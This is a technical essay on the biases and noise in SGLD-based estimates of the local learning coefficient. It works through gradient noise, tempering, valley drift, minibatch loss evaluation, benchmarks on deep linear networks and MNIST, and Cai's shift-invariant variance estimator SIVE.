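Take a quadratic loss with its minimum at w* = 0 and positive curvature in all d directions, and leave out the tether. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. With independent batches of m examples, the gradient nβ∇L_m then has covariance (nβ)²Σ/m. One SGLD step changes the squared distance from the minimum, on average, by

εd − εnβ⟨w, ∇Lₙ⟩ + (ε²/4)(nβ)² [tr(Σ)/m + ‖∇Lₙ‖²].

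The injected noise contributes εd, and the inward pull of the full gradient contributes the second term. The bracket comes from the squared length of the gradient step. For a quadratic loss, ⟨w, ∇Lₙ⟩ is exactly twice the excess loss. After the chain has settled, the squared distance stays the same on average, so we can set the expression to zero and divide by 2ε:

average estimate = d/2 + ε(nβ)² tr(Σ)/(8m) + ε(nβ)² × (average of ‖∇Lₙ‖²)/8.

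The true LLC is d/2. Gradient noise adds the middle term, ε(nβ)² tr(Σ)/(8m). The last term is the discretization error, which would be there even with exact gradients.

This term doesn't depend on the curvature, because in a steep direction the noise moves the chain less far but each displacement raises the loss more, and the two effects cancel. The shift depends on the data only through tr(Σ), the total variance of the single-example gradients. One can measure tr(Σ) at w* as the mean squared length of those gradients minus the squared length of the full gradient. A tether matters only in flat directions. If the noise and the curvature have the same main directions, the tether multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature c by nβc/(nβc + γ).

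In a regular model that fits its data, Σ is close to the curvature matrix J of the average loss, and the gradient-noise term is about nβ/m times the discretization term. With nβ = 72,000 and a batch size of m = 500, the gradient-noise term is about 145 times as large.

The shift is then proportional to tr(J), a common measure of sharpness. This matters for comparisons between networks, because the LLC of a regular model doesn't depend on curvature. Of two solutions with the same LLC, SGLD will give the sharper one the higher estimate. The same can happen between checkpoints of one network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) used a bracket-matching task to measure the curvature of 144 components of the language model Pythia-1B throughout its training. The trace of the curvature matrix fell by a median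 factor of 9.4 before rising again late in training. If the gradient variance follows the same course, gradient noise at fixed sampler settings adds about nine times as much to the early estimates as to the later ones, which would look like a fall in complexity.

### What tempering changes

In a direction where single-example gradients have variance σ², the noise ratio is ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m). With n = 10,000, ε = 0.00001, m = 32 and σ² = 1, the recommended nβ = n/log n is about 1,086. The ratio is then 0.09, and each constrained direction contributes 0.55 to the estimate instead of 0.5. Without tempering, at nβ = n, the ratio is 7.8, so the chain behaves much like plain SGD and each constrained direction contributes 4.4.

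Tempering therefore lowers the ratio by a factor of (log n)², or about 85, if the step size stays the same. Users may increase the step size, however, because the tempered target is three times as wide and the chain stays stable with steps 9.2 times as large. With steps that large, tempering lowers the ratio only 9.2-fold, to 0.85.

Even with tempering, the ratio still grows with the dataset, since n/log n grows almost as fast as n. With a million data points and the same step and batch size, it is about 400. Lowering nβ below n/log n would reduce it, but the samples would then come from parameters with higher losses, further from the limit that defines the LLC.

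### Noise across a valley

For a degenerate case, return to the regression model with prediction uvx and a true product uv of zero, where the inputs x and labels y are independent with variance 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the average loss is ½u²v² plus a constant. Write g for the batch average of the residual term uvx² − xy. The minibatch gradient is then

∇L_m = g × (v, u).

At a given parameter, every batch gives a gradient along the same line, and only its length and sign vary.

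The valleys u = 0 and v = 0 are mirror images, so it is enough to describe v = 0. There the gradient is g × (0, u), which points straight across the valley, so there is no gradient noise along the valley. Across the valley, the curvature and the variance of single-example gradients are both u².

While v settles, which takes a few hundred steps at typical settings, u hardly moves. The quadratic formula therefore applies at each position u. Wherever u² is well above γ/nβ, the local average of nβ times the excess loss is

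½ × [1 + ε(nβ)²u²/(4m)].

At nβ = 72,000, ε = 10⁻⁷ and m = 500, the bracket is 1 + 0.26u². The estimate is 0.50 for a chain started at u = 0.1, about 0.63 at u = 1 and about 1.7 at u = 3, even though all three parameters have an LLC of ½ and give exactly the same predictions.

Lau and colleagues tested whether the estimate depends on such changes of scale. They multiplied one layer of a small ReLU network by a constant and divided the next layer by the same constant, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The estimate stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had set the step sizes of the two layers by hand to offset the rescaling. The result therefore doesn't apply to a sampler that uses the same step size for every parameter.

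### A pull towards the crossing

Gradient noise also moves the chain along the valley. Before the injected noise and the tether act, one step takes (u, v) to (u − agv, v − agu), with a = εnβ/2. When we square the new coordinates and subtract, the cross terms cancel, and

u′² − v′² = [1 − (εnβ/2)²g²] × (u² − v²).

Unless the step is enormous, this brings u² and v² closer together, whatever the sign of g. The chain stays near the valleys, where uv is close to zero, so the change moves it towards the origin. The origin is the most degenerate point of the model because the valleys cross there, and the multiplicity is 2 instead of 1.

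Since g² averages about 1/m on the valley, gradient noise shrinks u² at the rate ε(nβ)²/(4m) per unit of diffusion time. A Gaussian tether centred on the origin with that strength would have the same effect. With the settings above, the strength is 0.26, compared with a typical γ of 1. Over a run of 50,000 steps, the noise reduces u² by 0.13 percent, too little to notice, but the extra spread across the valley appears within a few hundred steps.

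Langevin motion is pulled towards the crossing even with exact gradients. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies the exact diffusion as the inverse temperature goes to infinity, which confines it to the set of zero-loss parameters. Larsson groups these points by LLC and multiplicity and derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each group. The motion drifts towards points with a lower LLC, or with the same LLC and a higher multiplicity, and the pull can grow without bound near such points. For the loss u⁴v², a diffusion that starts on the valley v = 0 eventually reaches the flatter valley u = 0 and stays in it.

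For u²v², Larsson's heuristic calculation, converted to the time scale of the SGLD update, gives

du = −1/(2u) dt + dB

along the valley v = 0. The pull arises because the valley gets wider towards the origin. In the limit, the diffusion reaches the origin with certainty and stops there. Starting from u = 1, it has arrived by time t with probability exp(−1/(2t)). An even chance takes 0.72 units of time, or about 7 million steps of size 10⁻⁷. After 50,000 steps the probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

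Fluctuations across the valley cause this drift, so gradient noise multiplies the drift by the same factor by which it multiplies the loss, 1 + ε(nβ)²u²/(4m). Larsson's theory doesn't cover this case because it requires noise of equal strength in all directions. The paper describes noise whose covariance equals the loss's matrix of second derivatives as a case of particular interest, but its methods don't immediately apply there. On the valleys of the uvx model, gradient noise has this covariance up to a constant factor.

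With a tether of strength 1 centred on the origin, an exact sampler would return an estimate of about 0.42 at nβ = 72,000. If the chain runs long enough to explore both valleys, a rough calculation suggests that gradient noise raises this to about 0.45. The noise widens the spread across the valleys, which adds 0.034, and strengthens the pull towards the origin, which subtracts 0.003. The noisy estimate is closer to the true value of 0.5 only because the noise happens to cancel part of the error from the tether.

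### SGLD against an exact sampler

The most direct test of minibatch gradients compares SGLD with MALA, which uses exact gradients and corrects its own discretization error. Furman and Lau (2024) ran this comparison in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* because switching to minibatches gives up the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. Their network had ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty ReLU neurons. They varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 points and ran both samplers from the same parameter with ε = 10⁻⁵, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, using batches of 32 for SGLD. The estimates agreed "almost exactly" at every dataset size, and SGLD was far faster on the large datasets.

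The formula for the noise ratio suggests they should have differed. At n = 100,000, nβ is about 8,700, and a gradient variance of 1 would give a noise ratio of 5.9. Each constrained direction would then contribute nearly 3.5 to the estimate instead of 0.5.

The noiseless labels probably explain this. Furman and Lau generated them from the true network and started both chains at the true parameters, where every single-example gradient of the squared error is exactly zero. As a chain moves away, the gradients grow only in proportion to its small prediction errors. In the uvx model at u = 1, with standard Gaussian inputs and the settings of this test at n = 100,000, the noise ratio is 5.9 if the labels have unit variance and 0.0014 if they are noiseless.

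So the test shows that SGLD works when the model fits every example perfectly. It is weak evidence about real data, where different examples are best fit by different parameters and gradient noise remains at the minimum. The comparison also might not reveal a chain that was too short, because two chains with the same starting point and step size can both fall short by similar amounts. Lau and colleagues' tests on deep linear networks also used noiseless labels, so they are weak evidence about real data too.

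### The deep linear network benchmark

Those tests also compared the estimates with only a lower bound on the true LLC. Lau and colleagues drew the weights at random and used Aoyagi's formula, which gives the smallest LLC among all the parameters that compute the right function. The LLC at the chain's starting point could have been higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland designed a benchmark in which the exact value at the starting point is known, and they added Gaussian noise to the labels.

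The benchmark uses networks whose layers all have the same width, and it generates two kinds of starting point. "Special" parameters are the most degenerate. Each layer begins as a diagonal matrix with zeros elsewhere, and every layer has the same number of ones. "Generic" parameters are usually less degenerate, because each layer gets a random rank and its rows and columns are shuffled. The benchmark then applies random invertible changes of basis to the layers of both kinds, which makes the weights look more realistic and leaves the LLC unchanged. Aoyagi's formula is exact at special parameters, so these networks can have up to 100 million parameters. At generic parameters, finding the exact LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits the networks to about 10,000 parameters.

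Each estimate comes from a single chain of 50,000 steps, of which Hitchcock and Hoogland keep the last tenth. They use a million data points, batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and repeat the test on 100 networks. They compare five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- RMSPropSGLD, which divides each parameter's step size by a running estimate of its gradient's size;
- AdamSGLD, which does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps;
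- SGHMC, which has momentum and a fixed friction;
- SGNHT, which has momentum and adjusts its friction as in adaptive Langevin dynamics.

In networks of about 10 million parameters, every sampler had an average error near zero at special parameters for some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less from network to network and more often ranked the networks in the right order. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters and narrower at 100 million. Hitchcock and Hoogland present these errors as plots, so the comparison is mostly qualitative.

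In the small networks, plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but consistently too low at special ones. Larger steps didn't help much at the special parameters and made more chains fail. On a quadratic loss, gradient noise raises the estimate, so some other error must have outweighed it, most likely because the chains were too short.

The uvx model shows why estimates at degenerate points are prone to being too low. Suppose a chain starts at the origin with nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷. After 50,000 steps, each coordinate has moved by at most 0.07, and the loss has only begun to limit the chain's movement. The estimate is roughly 0.2, compared with 0.42 after the chain has explored the valleys. Gradient noise has little effect on this run because it is zero at the origin and grows with distance from it. A chain that starts at u = 1 settles quickly, but gradient noise raises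 its estimate.

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimated the learning coefficient at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland do not explain why. Part of the cause may be how these samplers set their step size. It depends on the gradient of the current batch, which biases the average step, as in some versions of tamed SGLD. A step size that varies with position also requires a correction term in the drift, which the benchmark's versions omit.

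We can't attribute any sampler's error in the benchmark to gradient noise, because the benchmark includes no run with exact gradients and uses only one batch size. The paper also doesn't give the variance of the label noise, which sets the size of the gradient noise. For the comparison of special and generic parameters, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose each sampler's step size for the best average accuracy. A larger step lets the chain explore further, which corrects an estimate that is too low, but it also increases the discretization error and the gradient noise, which push the estimate up. An average error near zero can therefore come from errors that cancel.

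SGNHT and SGHMC were about equally accurate in the small networks, even though only SGNHT can absorb gradient noise through its friction. This indirectly suggests that gradient noise wasn't their main source of error, although each had its own step size.

### Settings in practice

The next table lists settings that Lau and colleagues used and the noise ratio for each, given a gradient variance of 1. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers, n is assumed to be the size of the full training set. For the transformer, Lau and colleagues give β = 1/log(100), so n and the sampler's batch size are both assumed to be 100, the batch size used in training.

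| Network | nβ | Batch size | Step size ε | Noise ratio at unit variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, n = 100,000 | 8,700 | 32 | 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 |
| Deep linear, 10,000 parameters | 8,700 | 500 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.019 |
| Deep linear, 100,000 parameters | 72,000 | 500 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 |
| Deep linear, 100 million parameters | 72,000 | 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.052 |
| ReLU network on MNIST | 5,500 | 512 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 |
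| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 4,600 | 2,048 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 |
| Two-layer transformer | 22 | 100 | 10⁻³ | 0.0012 |

Under the quadratic formula, the shift in the LLC is the last column times half of tr(Σ), the total gradient variance. For the MNIST network, whose estimated LLC was around 1,000, the total variance would have to be about 140 to change the estimate by 1 percent. For ResNet18, a total variance of 1,000 would add about 0.26. At these settings, gradient noise at w* is probably a minor source of error for the image classifiers, and also for the transformer if the assumed n and batch size are right. If the transformer used nβ = 72,000 instead of 22, with the same step and batch size, its noise ratio at unit variance would be about 13,000.

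The shift depends on the gradient variance at the points the chain visits, which in transformers can be far from w*. The two-layer transformer has 3.4 million parameters, and its tether to w* had strength γ = 100, so the chain spreads by about 0.1 per parameter in flat directions. If most directions are flat, the typical distance from w* is around 180.

Ji and colleagues found that SGLD chains in Pythia-1B, at standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the tether to the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the tether, not the loss. So they replaced SGLD with random Gaussian displacements, weighted by the loss and restricted to a region where the predictions barely change. Displacements of 2.5 percent of a weight's typical size kept all the draws inside this region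 in 99.96 percent of cases, but displacements of 20 percent did so in only 52 percent of cases.

Inside the region, the average loss was almost exactly quadratic for the smallest displacements, with a small fourth-order correction for larger ones. Across training, the SGLD estimates correlated with this fourth-order part (partial rank correlation 0.50) but not with the curvature (−0.07). The formula for a quadratic loss, with Σ measured at w*, therefore predicts the gradient-noise error of such chains poorly.

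The correct value is also unclear. The quadratic part of Ji and colleagues' estimate kept growing as they raised nβ relative to γ, roughly as the 0.6 power of nβ/γ over the upper part of the range. The curvatures form a continuous spectrum with no gap between constrained and free directions, so a higher nβ always makes more directions contribute to the estimate.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tried plain SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on single attention heads of a four-layer transformer, with step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. With plain SGLD, the curves of the estimated learning coefficient over training changed with the step size, and the loss along the chains had more spikes than with RMSPropSGLD. Either discretization error or gradient noise could cause this. Varying the batch size at a fixed step size would separate the two effects, but none of these experiments did so.

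### What is unproved for singular losses

The quadratic formula requires the chain to settle into an invariant distribution and ⟨w, ∇Lₙ⟩ to equal twice the excess loss. Singular losses can violate both conditions. The tethered uvx model, for example, has no invariant distribution at a fixed step size, and Ye and colleagues' first-order bias theorem doesn't cover it. No general result gives the size or even the sign of the gradient-noise shift at a singular minimum.

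The valley calculation isn't a proof either, because it assumes that the chain settles across the valley much faster than it moves along it. This assumption fails near the origin, where the valley is about as wide as it is long and where the LLC has its higher multiplicity.

Larsson proves that the quantities describing the exact diffusion's motion converge on each class of points, but leaves open whether the diffusion itself converges to the proposed limit. How the motions on different classes join into a single process is also unproved. The theory requires a real-analytic loss, which excludes many ReLU networks. It describes continuous time, so it doesn't cover finite steps or minibatches.

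Hitchcock and Hoogland call the region that SGLD explores in practice its "effective support", and they consider what determines it a central open question. They point out that a convergence theorem for bounded parameter spaces wouldn't explain their results with a Gaussian tether. An explanation would have to cover chains that stay near w* for the length of a run without reaching equilibrium.

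## What error comes from measuring the loss on minibatches?

Evaluation noise is the gap between the minibatch loss and the full-data loss at the same parameter. We can isolate it by taking the chain's path as given, whatever distribution it follows. The estimator nβ × (average loss − Lₙ(w*)) subtracts the baseline loss at w* from the average loss along the path, and measuring either on minibatches introduces error.

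### How nβ magnifies the noise

If the losses of single examples have standard deviation s, the loss on a random batch of m examples differs from Lₙ by about s/√m. The LLC estimate multiplies this error by nβ, making it about nβs/√m. With n = 10,000, nβ = 1,086, m = 32 and s = 1, one batch gives an error of about 192, whereas the true LLC of a regular model with ten parameters is 5.

Averaging over the chain reduces the error slowly. With 4,000 independent batches the error is still about 3, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 3.7 million batches.

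The baseline is more sensitive because its error never averages out. Estimating Lₙ(w*) from a single batch of 32 shifts the LLC estimate by about 192 in either direction, however long the chain runs. Several chains that share the baseline will give similar estimates that are all wrong. Lau and colleagues list two causes of negative LLC estimates, a starting point that isn't a minimum and a chain that moves to lower loss, but a baseline batch with an unusually high loss also produces them.

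The published algorithm of Lau and colleagues remedies this error by computing the loss at w* on the full dataset. In the example above, this takes 10,000 loss evaluations, compared with 128,000 for the 4,000 minibatches.

Furman and Lau print the estimator with a factor of 1/β where it should have β. Implementing the formula as printed multiplies both the estimate and its noise by (log n)², which is 85 at n = 10,000.

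The comparison of SGLD with MALA could not have revealed noise in the baseline loss, because it used noiseless labels. With such labels, every example has the same loss at the true parameters, so any minibatch gives the exact baseline. A trained model fits some real examples well and others badly, so s, the spread of the per-example losses, is larger on real data.

### Recording before or after the step

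A sampler can record the batch loss before or after using that batch to update the parameters. Lau and colleagues' algorithm records it before, so the loss on a fresh batch is correct on average. A loss recorded after the update is too low because the model has already fitted that batch slightly, much as training loss is lower than test loss.

To find the size of the shift, write e(w) = L_m(w) − Lₙ(w) for the evaluation noise of one batch. Its gradient ∇e is the gradient noise of the same batch. The update moves the parameters by −(εnβ/2)∇e, plus terms that on average have no connection with ∇e. To first order, this changes e by

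∇e · (−(εnβ/2)∇e) = −(εnβ/2)‖∇e‖².

The average of ‖∇e‖² is tr(Σ)/m, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. Multiplying by nβ gives the shift in the estimated LLC:

−ε(nβ)² tr(Σ)/(2m).

On a quadratic loss, recording the minibatch loss after the step instead of before it lowers the estimate by four times as much as gradient noise raises it through the chain's distribution. With n = 10,000, ε = 0.00001, batches of 32 and unit gradient variance, each constrained direction contributes 0.55 if the sampler records before the step and 0.36 if it records afterwards, compared with a true contribution of 0.5. Once the noise ratio exceeds about one third, recording afterwards makes the contribution negative. Taking more draws reduces the random part of evaluation noise but doesn't reduce this error.

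### What shuffling changes

Recording the loss before each step doesn't prevent bias when the sampler reuses its batches, as it does after Lau and colleagues' single shuffle. Suppose there are two batches, A and B. Their gradient errors must add up to zero, so if A has error g, B has error −g. The sampler takes a step on B just before it uses A, and that step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on A relative to the average. The recorded loss is therefore too high.

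The same happens with many batches. The batches already used in a pass are, on average, slightly opposite to those still to come. Let x be the number of batches in a pass multiplied by the fraction of the distance to the minimum that the chain covers in one step. For a quadratic loss with the same curvature for every example, and a model that fits its data, each constrained direction adds

β × [1 − x/(eˣ − 1)]

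to the estimate. This is close to zero when x is small and approaches β when the chain forgets a batch well before the pass ends. At n = 10,000, β is 0.11, so shuffling can add up to 0.11 to a true contribution of 0.5, and in steep directions a larger batch hardly helps. Evaluating the loss on separate, independently drawn batches removes this shift.

Shuffling also has an advantage. Each example counts exactly once in a complete pass, so the random errors cancel over that pass if the examples' relative losses hardly change as the parameters move. In Lau and colleagues' largest runs, the 5,000 steps they kept cover 2.5 passes through a million data points. With s = 1, independent batches of 500 would leave a random error of about 46 in the estimate, while shuffled batches leave about 14, all from the incomplete pass. Keeping a whole number of passes would remove nearly all of the error that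 remains with shuffling.

### Differences on the same batch

Another way to reduce the noise is to record L_m(w) − L_m(w*) at each step, computing both losses on the same batch. The average is still Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*), but an example that is hard at both parameters no longer adds noise. This applies the idea of gradient control variates to losses.

Near w*, the difference between an example's loss and its loss at w* is approximately its gradient multiplied by the displacement. In a regular model that fits its data, with d constrained directions, the variance of this difference along the chain is about d/(nβ). The error from one batch is then √(d × nβ/m) instead of nβs/√m. With the settings above and d = 1, the error falls from 192 to about 6, and averaging over 4,000 batches reduces it to 0.09. With d = 1,000, the error from one batch is 184, so using the difference helps little when s = 1.

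Subtracting the same batch's loss at w* takes almost no extra computation, because the pass that computes the full-data baseline already produces every example's loss there. Storing a million such losses takes about four megabytes. The stored losses can be used only if the model is deterministic, with no dropout or random changes to the inputs. Over whole passes through shuffled data, same-batch differences have exactly the same average as differences from the full-data baseline. They don't correct the shift caused by recording the loss after the step, because the batch's error at w* is zero on average.

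Another option is to evaluate larger batches at fewer parameter vectors. The 4,000 minibatches contain 128,000 examples in total, enough to compute the full-data loss at 12 parameter vectors. Those losses have no evaluation noise, but 12 samples describe the chain less well. If the samples are independent, using only 12 adds an error of about √(λ/12), which stays below 3 for an LLC λ of up to about 110. Since neighbouring SGLD samples are so similar, evaluating only widely spaced ones loses little information. Lau and colleagues used full-data losses to test whether rescaling a network's layers changes the estimate.

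### Checking an implementation

Many researchers estimate the LLC with devinterp, a Python library from the research group Timaeus. *Welcome to devinterp's documentation!* (Timaeus, 2024) describes a version in which the estimator is a callback, a function that the sampler calls as it runs. It warns that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science". *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind, Snikkers and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0, which returns the loss at every step, including the burn-in, and stores a separate loss for every token of text.

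Neither description specifies how the library computes the baseline or whether it records losses before or after the update. Two tests can settle this for any implementation. If the sampler records the loss before updating, the first entry in the loss trace must equal the loss at w* on the first batch, because the model is still at w*. The second test checks the baseline by setting the step size to zero, which keeps the chain at w*. The estimate there should be zero, and its spread over repeated runs shows the combined error from the baseline and the recorded losses.

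The quick-start example in *DevInterp* sets nβ to 30, the theoretical value for only about 150 data points, and takes 200 draws from each of four chains. This low nβ makes evaluation noise much less of a problem. With batches of 32 and s = 1, one batch gives an error of about 5, and averaging 800 independent draws reduces it to 0.2. However, any low nβ also increases the finite-temperature error.

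The library can also evaluate the loss on additional datasets at each draw, using a chosen number of batches. If these batches are random and independent of those used to update the chain, their losses have neither the recording-order error nor the shift from shuffling.

### Using the variance of the loss

The baseline is a more fundamental problem for a network partway through training, because its parameters w* are usually not at a minimum. The chain can move to lower losses, which makes the estimate negative. Toru Imai's 2019 estimator avoids the baseline by using the variance of the loss.

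Write t for nβ, and let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−t × excess loss) over the neighbourhood of a minimum. Up to logarithmic factors, Z(t) falls like t^(−λ), so log Z(t) is approximately −λ log t. The first derivative of log Z is minus the average excess loss, which gives the usual estimator. The second derivative is the variance of the loss, and the second derivative of −λ log t is λ/t². Therefore

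λ ≈ (nβ)² × variance of Lₙ(w) over the samples.

Adding a constant to the loss changes neither side of the formula, so it needs no baseline. According to Cai, Imai proved that this estimate converges to λ as n grows, if the assumptions of singular learning theory hold and β is proportional to 1/log n.

If the excess loss follows the gamma distribution, estimating its variance to the same relative accuracy as its mean takes about 2λ + 6 times as many independent samples. This is seven times as many for λ = ½ and about 2,000 times as many for λ = 1,000.

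The variance-based estimate is also more sensitive than the mean-based one to errors in the chain. For the loss u², exact-gradient steps multiply the mean-based estimate by 1/(1 − εnβ/2) and the variance-based estimate by the square of that factor. Gaussian gradient noise multiplies the mean-based estimate by 1 + r and the variance-based estimate by (1 + r)², where r is the noise ratio.

Even with perfect samples, the two estimates can differ because of directions that the loss only partly constrains. If the tether and the loss are equally strong in some direction, that direction contributes ¼ to the mean-based estimate and ⅛ to the variance-based one.

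Evaluation noise causes the largest error. In the mean-based estimator it averages towards zero, but in a variance it always adds. The variance of the recorded losses is the variance of Lₙ along the path plus the average variance of the noise, so the estimate is too high by

(nβ)² s²/m.

This is the square of the error that one batch causes in the mean-based estimator. In the running example it is 192², or about 37,000, and more draws don't reduce it. In a well-fitted regular model, same-batch differences lower the excess to 2nβ/m times the LLC, but that is still 68 times the LLC at these settings, so they aren't enough here either.

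### Subtracting the noise with repeated evaluations

Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), published in June 2026, measures the noise and subtracts it. At each retained parameter, it computes the loss on N independent batches, where N is at least two. The average of these losses estimates Lₙ(w), and their spread shows how noisy that average is, because the true loss is the same for all of them. The estimate is

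(nβ)² × [variance of the averages between parameters − mean of (variance within a parameter)/N].

With two batches per parameter, this is almost exactly (nβ)² times the covariance between two series of losses along the chain. The path affects both series, but their noise is independent, so only the variation along the path remains. Statisticians have long used this kind of subtraction in the analysis of variance, as Cai acknowledges.

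Cai proves that for any fixed path the estimate is correct on average, even if the noise is stronger at some parameters than at others. The chain doesn't need to have converged, because SIVE estimates the variance of the losses at the parameters the chain visited. The proof requires that the evaluation batches not be used to move the chain. If a batch is also used to compute a step, the path depends on that batch's errors, and they no longer average to zero once the path is fixed.

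The estimate can be negative when the noise is large. Replacing negative values with zero makes the result too high on average, especially with few batches per parameter. In Cai's test with N = 2 on the loss u²v², this replacement gave 1.83 ± 1.20, while the correct value is about 0.42.

### The toy experiments

Cai tested the estimators on the losses u² and u²v², both with a true LLC of ½. The chains used exact gradients with nβ = 10,000 and ran for 100,000 steps, of which Cai discarded the first 30 percent. Each recorded loss had Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.002, and N was 64. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over five runs.

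| Estimator | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, exact baseline, no evaluation noise | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.04 |
| Mean loss, lowest recorded loss as baseline | 11.0 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 0.3 |
| Uncorrected variance | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.68 ± 0.09 |
| SIVE | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |

The errors closely match the formulas. Averaging 64 evaluations leaves a noise variance of 0.002²/64, which adds 6.25 to the estimate once multiplied by (nβ)². For u², the variance-based value at this step size is 0.554, so the uncorrected estimate should be about 6.80. SIVE removes the 6.25 and gives a value close to 0.554. Discretization makes this value higher than ½.

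Using the lowest recorded loss as the baseline is risky, as the second row shows. The lowest of 70,000 noisy values is likely to have a large negative error, and an error of only 0.001 adds 10 to the estimate.

SIVE removes the bias caused by evaluation noise but not the randomness. For u², SIVE's standard deviation is 0.036, about the same as the 0.034 of the uncorrected variance. For u²v², SIVE averages 0.43, close to the finite-temperature target of 0.425. But with a standard deviation of 0.10, five runs are too few to clearly distinguish that target from the limiting value of 0.5.

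### Five networks trained on MNIST

Cai then trained five small fully connected networks on MNIST handwritten digits for 100 epochs, saving each network after every epoch. At each checkpoint, five chains sampled around the saved parameters with nβ = 10,000. The gradients used batches of 1,024, and each loss evaluation used 512 batches of 64. The next table gives averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Uncorrected variance | Noise correction | SIVE |
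|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,699 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 801 | 621 | 180 |
| 100 | 559 | 331 | 228 |

At epoch 40, the correction made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected variance, even after averaging over 512 batches. The size of the correction implies that the losses of single examples had a standard deviation of about 0.45 at the sampled parameters. If the loss had been measured on only one batch of 64 at each sampled parameter, the noise term would have been about 318,000.

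Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell by 242, while the corrected variance, SIVE, rose by 48. The uncorrected variance fell because evaluation noise decreased by more than the variation along the path increased. The pattern appeared in all five networks, where SIVE reached its lowest value between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28 to 39 percent.

A simpler solution for this dataset would have been to compute the exact loss at every second parameter. Each evaluation used 32,768 examples, more than half of the 60,000 in the training set, so this would have used fewer examples in total and left no evaluation noise to subtract. SIVE is more useful when the dataset is too large to compute the exact loss this way.

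### What the corrected variance measures

SIVE corrects the measured losses but doesn't change the chain's distribution. At the step size and batch size of the MNIST runs, a direction with unit gradient variance has a noise ratio of 0.24. On a quadratic loss, gradient noise alone would raise the variance-based estimate in that direction by about 55 percent, and SIVE would reproduce this error.

The result also depends on the slope at the starting point. A linear loss with gradient g has no curvature, but its corrected variance is (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, where γ is the strength of the tether, and its mean-based estimate is the negative of that. These opposite effects of the slope probably account for much of the difference at epoch 1, where the mean-based estimate was −3,161 and SIVE gave 1,385. When Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss along each path, the late rise remained in only two of the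 five networks.

The localization scale matters at least as much. Cai set the tether's width to a multiple of the typical weight size in the network and repeated the measurements at four multiples:

| Tether width ÷ typical weight size | SIVE at epoch 40 | Change in SIVE by epoch 100 | Change in uncorrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | +6 | −346 |
| 1 | 180 | +48 | −242 |
| 2 | 463 | +101 | −8 |
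| 4 | 840 | +53 | +76 |

SIVE rose late in training in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and tether width, so the direction of the change is fairly robust. But its value depends strongly on the width, and making the tether eight times wider raises the epoch-40 result 13-fold. At the largest width, the uncorrected variance also rises on average, so the noise no longer obscures the change.

The tether's width is set relative to the size of the weights, so it increases if the weights grow during training. At epoch 40, doubling the width multiplies SIVE by 2.6. At that rate, weights about 19 percent larger at epoch 100 would explain the whole average rise in SIVE at the main setting, even if the shape of the loss did not change. Repeating the measurements at a fixed absolute width would test this explanation.

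The chains moved each weight by almost exactly the width of the tether, which at the main setting is about the weight's own typical size. Samples this far from the checkpoint describe a broad region around it, so Cai presents SIVE as a diagnostic at a stated scale, not as an estimate of the LLC.
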